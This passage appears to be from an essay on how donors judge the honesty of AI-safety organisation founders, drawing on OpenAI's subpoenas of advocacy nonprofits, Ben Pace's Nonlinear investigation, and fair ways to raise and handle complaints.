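Suspicion discourages honest founders as well as dishonest ones. Suppose intrusive vetting puts off half of all deceptive founders and 5 per cent of sincere ones. If two out of 100 founders are deceptive, the vetting stops one of them and about five sincere founders. That is worthwhile if a deceptive founder does 20 times as much harm as a sincere one does good, but not if the harm and good are equal. A three-person research group shouldn't face the same scrutiny as a leading developer.

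AI-safety groups have already had to answer suspicions about who is behind them. During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, replied that OpenAI seemed to find it hard to believe his colleagues "actually care about this", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

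Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, another of the groups. He wrote on X that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, the company instead demanded all his communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. It is fair to ask who pays for a campaign, but a demand for years of correspondence takes up a small charity's time, leaves it with legal fees, and may frighten people who spoke to it in confidence, even if the suspicion turns out to be baseless.

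A donor who dismisses a founder's kept promises as cover but treats broken ones as proof of deception is being inconsistent. If deceptive founders keep their promises as often as sincere founders do, they also break them as often, and neither a kept promise nor a broken one is evidence of deception. A donor who counts a broken promise against the founder therefore has to count a kept one at least slightly in the founder's favour.

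It helps to write down in advance what evidence would reduce the suspicion. In 2010 a defender of the Singularity Institute invited XiXiDu to watch for a pattern of banned topics that might protect a hidden agenda, but also to remember all the critical discussions that nobody had banned.

### Raising a concern fairly

Pace's investigation shows how difficult this is even for someone careful. Nonlinear was a small organisation whose projects included a single form for applying to more than 30 AI-safety funders (Zerner, *Nonlinear (org)*). Pace spent 100 to 200 hours on his inquiries, interviewed 10 to 15 people, and concluded that two former employees had endured tiny pay, isolation and threats of retaliation. Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of the claims in his post. In its long reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, co-founder Woods (2023) wrote that the complaints came mostly from two of 21 employees,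 who had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted. She also said that one of them had made many accusations against other people.

Pace at first declined to bar the founders from his office, because anyone can abuse a system that punishes people on vague anonymous reports. When an informant told him that Nonlinear had failed to pay what it promised, he checked and told readers that the claim was mostly wrong, because the employees' pay was very low but generally what they had been promised. He also warned that he had gone looking for negative information, which matters because a long search finds something bad about most people. If 150 hours of searching would turn up equally damaging material on 60 per cent of dishonest founders and 30 per cent of honest ones, finding it only doubles the odds that a founder is dishonest.

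He gave the founders much less time than he gave himself. He put the accusations to them in a three-hour call only days before publishing. They asked for another week to collect documents and threatened to sue for defamation if he didn't wait, but he published anyway. One of his colleagues argued that the threat was intimidation and a reason to publish at once. But the events were more than a year old, so waiting another week would have done readers little harm. The documents also mattered because few outsiders had witnessed the events, and written records could help settle the disputes about payments and messages.

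Karnofsky handled his criticism of the Singularity Institute better. He opened with the director's comment on his draft and said its frankness had raised his opinion of the Institute. This was easier for him because he was criticising plans and competence and had no frightened witnesses to protect.

A fair complaint makes claims that others can check, such as "On 3 March the founder told us that the audit was finished, but on 10 March the auditor wrote that it had not begun." A director can act on that right away. Calling the founder a psychopath is useless to a board and legally risky for the writer. The complainant should attach the auditor's letter, separate what they saw from what they heard, and mention any innocent explanation they know of. The founder should then get the claims in writing and a reasonable time to answer, unless a warning would endanger someone or let the founder destroy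 records.

Concerns about a founder should go to someone who has the power to act and is not the founder's friend. Reports of missing money should go first to the independent directors and then to the state attorney general. If the founder controls the board, a funder may be a better person to tell. Publication is usually the last resort, because nobody can fully withdraw an accusation from the internet.

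A funder who receives a complaint doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth. Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Agreement Provisions*, the foundation asks a grantee how it responded to allegations, without accepting them as true. If the grantee's safeguards or investigation were inadequate, the foundation can suspend payments until the grantee improves them or, in extreme cases, end the grant, but it first gives the grantee a chance to respond. A donor can also decline without accusing anyone. GiveWell wrote in 2010 that it did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong opportunity for donors but was open to changing its mind.

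### Whether character still matters

In the comments on Pace's post, a reader called Holly argued that people were mistakenly blaming character for "bad engineering". Employees had lived and travelled with their employers under loose financial arrangements, and she worried that the community still thought people of good enough character could do without boundaries. Another commenter, Rob, replied that the worst allegations, about threatening people and shutting down criticism, "genuinely are matters of character". A third commenter thought both could be right, since Rob was explaining what had gone wrong and Holly was asking what to do next.

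An advantage of Holly's approach is that a donor can apply it without knowing anyone's motives. Anthropic's refusal to sell Bankman-Fried voting shares worked even though its leaders had badly underestimated his dishonesty. But rules still leave room for discretion. Somebody at OpenAI has to decide which decisions count as safety decisions, and a founder who resents an auditor can answer every question truthfully without revealing anything useful. Directors also need some courage to use their formal powers.

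The two views fit into one calculation. Let *d* be the share of the possible harm, *H*, that the rules leave a founder free to do. The expected harm is then *p* × *d* × *H*, so halving *p*, the chance of a bad founder, reduces it as much as halving *d*. At a new charity with three staff and no independent directors, *d* is close to 1 and the donor has to rely mostly on references. At a leading developer, *H* is so large that no judgment of character is precise enough, and most of the protection has to come from reducing *d*.

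A founder who irrevocably gives independent people the power to appoint the directors is less likely to be deceptive, because few deceptive founders would agree to that. A deceptive founder who did agree would be easier to remove.
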